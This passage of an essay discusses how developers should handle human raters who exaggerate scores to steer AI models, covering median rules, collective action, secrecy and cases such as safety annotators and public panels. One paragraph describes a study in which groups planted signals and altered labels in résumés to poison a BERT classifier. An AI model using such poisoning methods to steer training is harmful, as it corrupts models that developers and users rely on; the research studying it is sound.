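The developer could help them by banning low scores. A minimum score of 2.5 would bring the result back to 7, but only a minimum above 6.25 would raise it further. Renault and Trannoy acknowledge that such limits have an ethical drawback, because they rule out some results even if everyone wants them. With a minimum of 6.25, a panel that unanimously wanted 3 couldn't have it.

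None of this shows that exaggeration itself protects anyone. In the first example, sincere scores would have produced a mean of 3.1, which is slightly better for the minority than the 3 that strategic scores produced. The developer can also get exactly 3 from honest raters by adding fixed reports to the real ones and taking the median, as with the panel that had two nurses. With 100 raters, the fixed reports would be 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 9.9. Either way, the minority that benefits may be one that wants more flattery.

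The median works only when raters are choosing a single number. For whole answers, a strategyproof method can deprive the group of most of the benefit it could have had. Renault and Trannoy warn against insisting on truthfulness regardless of the consequences, and prefer to compare rules by their results. This is a good reason for a developer to tolerate some exaggeration when the alternatives are worse, but not to encourage it.

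### Reasons to correct it

Well-intentioned raters want different things and can undermine each other's efforts. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025) studied two groups acting on the same system at once. The researchers trained BERT, a language model, to predict people's occupations from their résumés. Each group planted its own signal in its members' résumés and changed their job labels so that the model would link the signal to an occupation the group chose. In some cases, a group that succeeded nearly 100% of the time alone succeeded only about 25% of the time when the other group also acted, even though neither was trying to stop the other.

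Karan and colleagues also describe groups that, like well-intentioned raters, want to improve a system for everyone, but they didn't include such groups in these experiments. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) derives limits on how far several groups can each succeed. These limits depend on the groups' sizes and how well their goals align.

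Sincere raters also disagree, so conflict alone is no reason to correct their feedback. A developer can respond to sincere disagreement, for instance by letting users choose the model's tone, but when both sides exaggerate, a mild difference of taste looks like a strong disagreement.

Exaggeration also gives more influence to people who know how to use it. Under the rule Boston used to assign pupils to schools until 2005, families who named a popular school first and missed out could also lose their second choice to families who had named it first. One well-informed parents' group advised its members on how to fill in the form. The city then switched to a rule that made honesty the best strategy. However, *Playing on a Level Field* (Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm, 2020) shows that in large school systems many sincere students, and many sophisticated ones, can prefer a rule like Boston's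 old one, while many others of both kinds prefer the kind that replaced it.

Dowding and van Hees reply that the unfairness comes from unequal knowledge, not from strategy. They think the chance to vote strategically is good for democracy because it encourages people to learn how the procedure works and what other citizens want. It may have that effect in a committee whose members meet and bargain, but an annotator usually works alone with a form and never learns what the other raters wanted or what the model did as a result. Organised groups are better placed to act strategically. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) points out that an algorithm can resist any one strategic person and still be influenced by a group.

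A developer that accepts exaggerated scores also becomes less able to tell what they mean. A rater might give a 0 because the advice was bad, to protest the tone, or to cancel out somebody else's 10. Dowding and van Hees concede that unpredictability is perhaps the strongest objection of this kind, since the result depends on what voters guess about each other. They answer that voters then have more reason to find out about each other, but raters who can't see each other's scores will still have to guess.

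A sceptic could reply that the ratings meant little even without exaggeration. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether ratings express real preferences before deciding how to combine them. A rater who exaggerates a firm view may well tell the developer more than a sincere rater who makes up an answer on the spot. But the developer learns only which way the exaggerator leans, and can't remove the exaggeration afterwards, because when exaggerators are rare, detection flags more sincere raters than strategic ones.

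Finally, nobody can hold raters accountable for aims they never state. Suppose a campaign against flattery leaves a model cold towards people in distress. The developer may not know about the campaign, and the raters never had to defend it. Coyne describes a related danger called responsibility laundering, in which a developer presents a decision as its raters' own while keeping most of the control. Hidden steering would make this easier, because the developer could blame the data.

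Citizens don't have to explain their votes either, and a secret ballot protects them from pressure. Dowding and van Hees add that even representatives answer to their constituents for how they vote, not for what they privately think. But unlike constituents, who can look up their representative's votes, the millions of people who use a model can't look up a rater's scores.

On balance, the arguments for welcoming exaggeration support listening to raters' objections, asking how much they care and protecting minorities, all of which a developer can do without accepting false scores. The case for correcting exaggeration is much weaker if the developer has given raters no other way to object, because they must then either give a false score or leave their objection unstated.

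### What to tell raters

A developer might try to get honest ratings by not telling annotators how it uses their feedback. Many annotators already get little context, according to *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024). In research the paper cites, more than half of annotators wanted more context, and over two thirds thought that knowing a task's purpose would help them.

The same paper cites evidence that people judge identical items differently when told how the labels will be used. They may do so sincerely rather than to steer the model. For example, an annotator who learns that the labels will train an assistant for children may object to a joke that would be fine elsewhere. A developer that hides the purpose to prevent strategic ratings would also lose sincere changes like this one.

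Secrecy is also unfair. Experienced annotators can often guess the rule, so secrecy mostly hides it from newcomers. Secrecy also treats raters as instruments, since they can't decide whether they want to help shape a model if nobody tells them they are doing so.

All raters should therefore know that their ratings may train a model, and roughly what the model is for. This notice should be on the task page, since most people in the experiment by Treiman and colleagues skipped an optional one. What else raters need to know depends on their job. A contractor who applies a policy needs to know the policy more than the formula, but members of a panel need to know the formula because they can't exercise authority without knowing how their votes count.

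A developer that hesitates to publish its combining rule because raters would exploit it has a good reason to look for another rule. A majority vote between two options, for example, works just as well when everybody understands it.

### A contracted safety annotator

Suppose a developer pays annotators to judge whether replies about medicines follow its safety policy. The policy lets the model state the standard dose of a common painkiller, but one annotator thinks every such reply should include a warning and marks those without one as violations.

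This job is extension, so the developer should ask raters whether the reply breaks a named rule, not how safe it seems. Raters should have a separate box to say whether the rule gives the wrong result in this case, and why. A pharmacist should check whether the dose is correct, because that is a matter of fact.

Five annotators can judge each reply by majority vote. If four of them each apply the rule correctly 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they split evenly on about 5% of replies. The fifth annotator can change the result only on those replies.

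The developer should check annotators' work against replies that its policy staff have already judged. The staff can also be wrong. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) cites research in which supposedly correct labels depended on hidden flaws, such as hospital logos that served as clues to a diagnosis. If several annotators disagree with the staff about the same reply, the staff should review their judgment. If an annotator keeps reporting violations in replies that the rule allows, the developer should first give them an explanation and then, if they continue, move them to different work.

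Objections in the separate box should go to the people who write the policy, who should answer them in writing. An objection should never lower an annotator's accuracy score or pay. The annotator who wants warnings can then argue for them openly and still label the replies correctly.

### A chatbot user who presses thumbs-down

Users who press a rating button provide evidence about what users like, but they have no authority over the model, because they choose whether to rate and may not resemble other users. Suppose 20% of users dislike flattery, and 3% of them rate the flattering replies they receive, compared with 0.5% of other users. If everyone receives the same number of flattering replies, people who dislike flattery provide 60% of the ratings on those replies, even if every rating is sincere.

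After a thumbs-down, the developer should ask what was wrong, with choices such as "incorrect", "too long" and "too flattering". It should then ask whether the user wants the change for themselves or for everyone. If a user wants less flattery for themselves, the developer can change that setting at once. The second question also lets users who are worried about other people say so without marking good advice as bad.

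The developer should count each account once per period and look at the share of complaints of each kind, instead of training directly on every thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A rise in complaints about flattery would be reason to investigate. The developer could then ask a random sample of users to compare replies with and without compliments, and train on those comparisons.

The random sample is also a check on the button ratings. If 60% of users who press the button object to flattery but only 20% of the sample do, the difference may come from a campaign or from who bothers to press the button. The developer doesn't need to know which, and it shouldn't penalise individual users, since it can't tell who was sincere. It should state beside the button that ratings may influence training. It should also give users a public page where they can argue for changes, and reply there to the most common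 requests.

### A representative public panel

Coyne recommends giving raters authority over politically controversial questions, such as whether a model should take a stance on a disputed election or decline to answer. A developer could, for example, invite a random sample of the public to settle one of these questions and agree in advance to follow the result.

The developer should ask the panel how the model ought to behave rather than ask for scores on individual replies. When there are two options, each member should have one vote. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that when raters can misreport which option they prefer but not how strongly, ordinary preference training approaches a strategyproof vote on each issue, so a panel can hold that vote directly. For questions of degree, such as how warm the model should be, the developer can add fixed reports to the members' answers and take the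 median, so that nobody gains by exaggerating. The panel should know the rule before it votes.

The developer should check that the panel represents the public and that its members understand the question. A small panel can miss minority views. A random panel of 20 has a 12% chance of including nobody who holds a view shared by a tenth of the public, compared with about 0.5% for a panel of 50. Agreement between members is not a sign of quality, and the designers' own answers are irrelevant. Members who vote to influence the model are doing what the developer asked, so the developer has no reason to screen for them. The developer should watch for people who try to buy votes or join under several names.

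Members can object openly before the vote. *The Consensus Trap* describes deliberative annotation, in which people discuss a case and share their reasons instead of only voting. Members who lose the vote should be able to publish their reasons alongside the result. If the developer later departs from the decision, it should say so publicly and take responsibility for the change. The developer should also set a date for a new panel to vote, because the model and the public's view of it will change.
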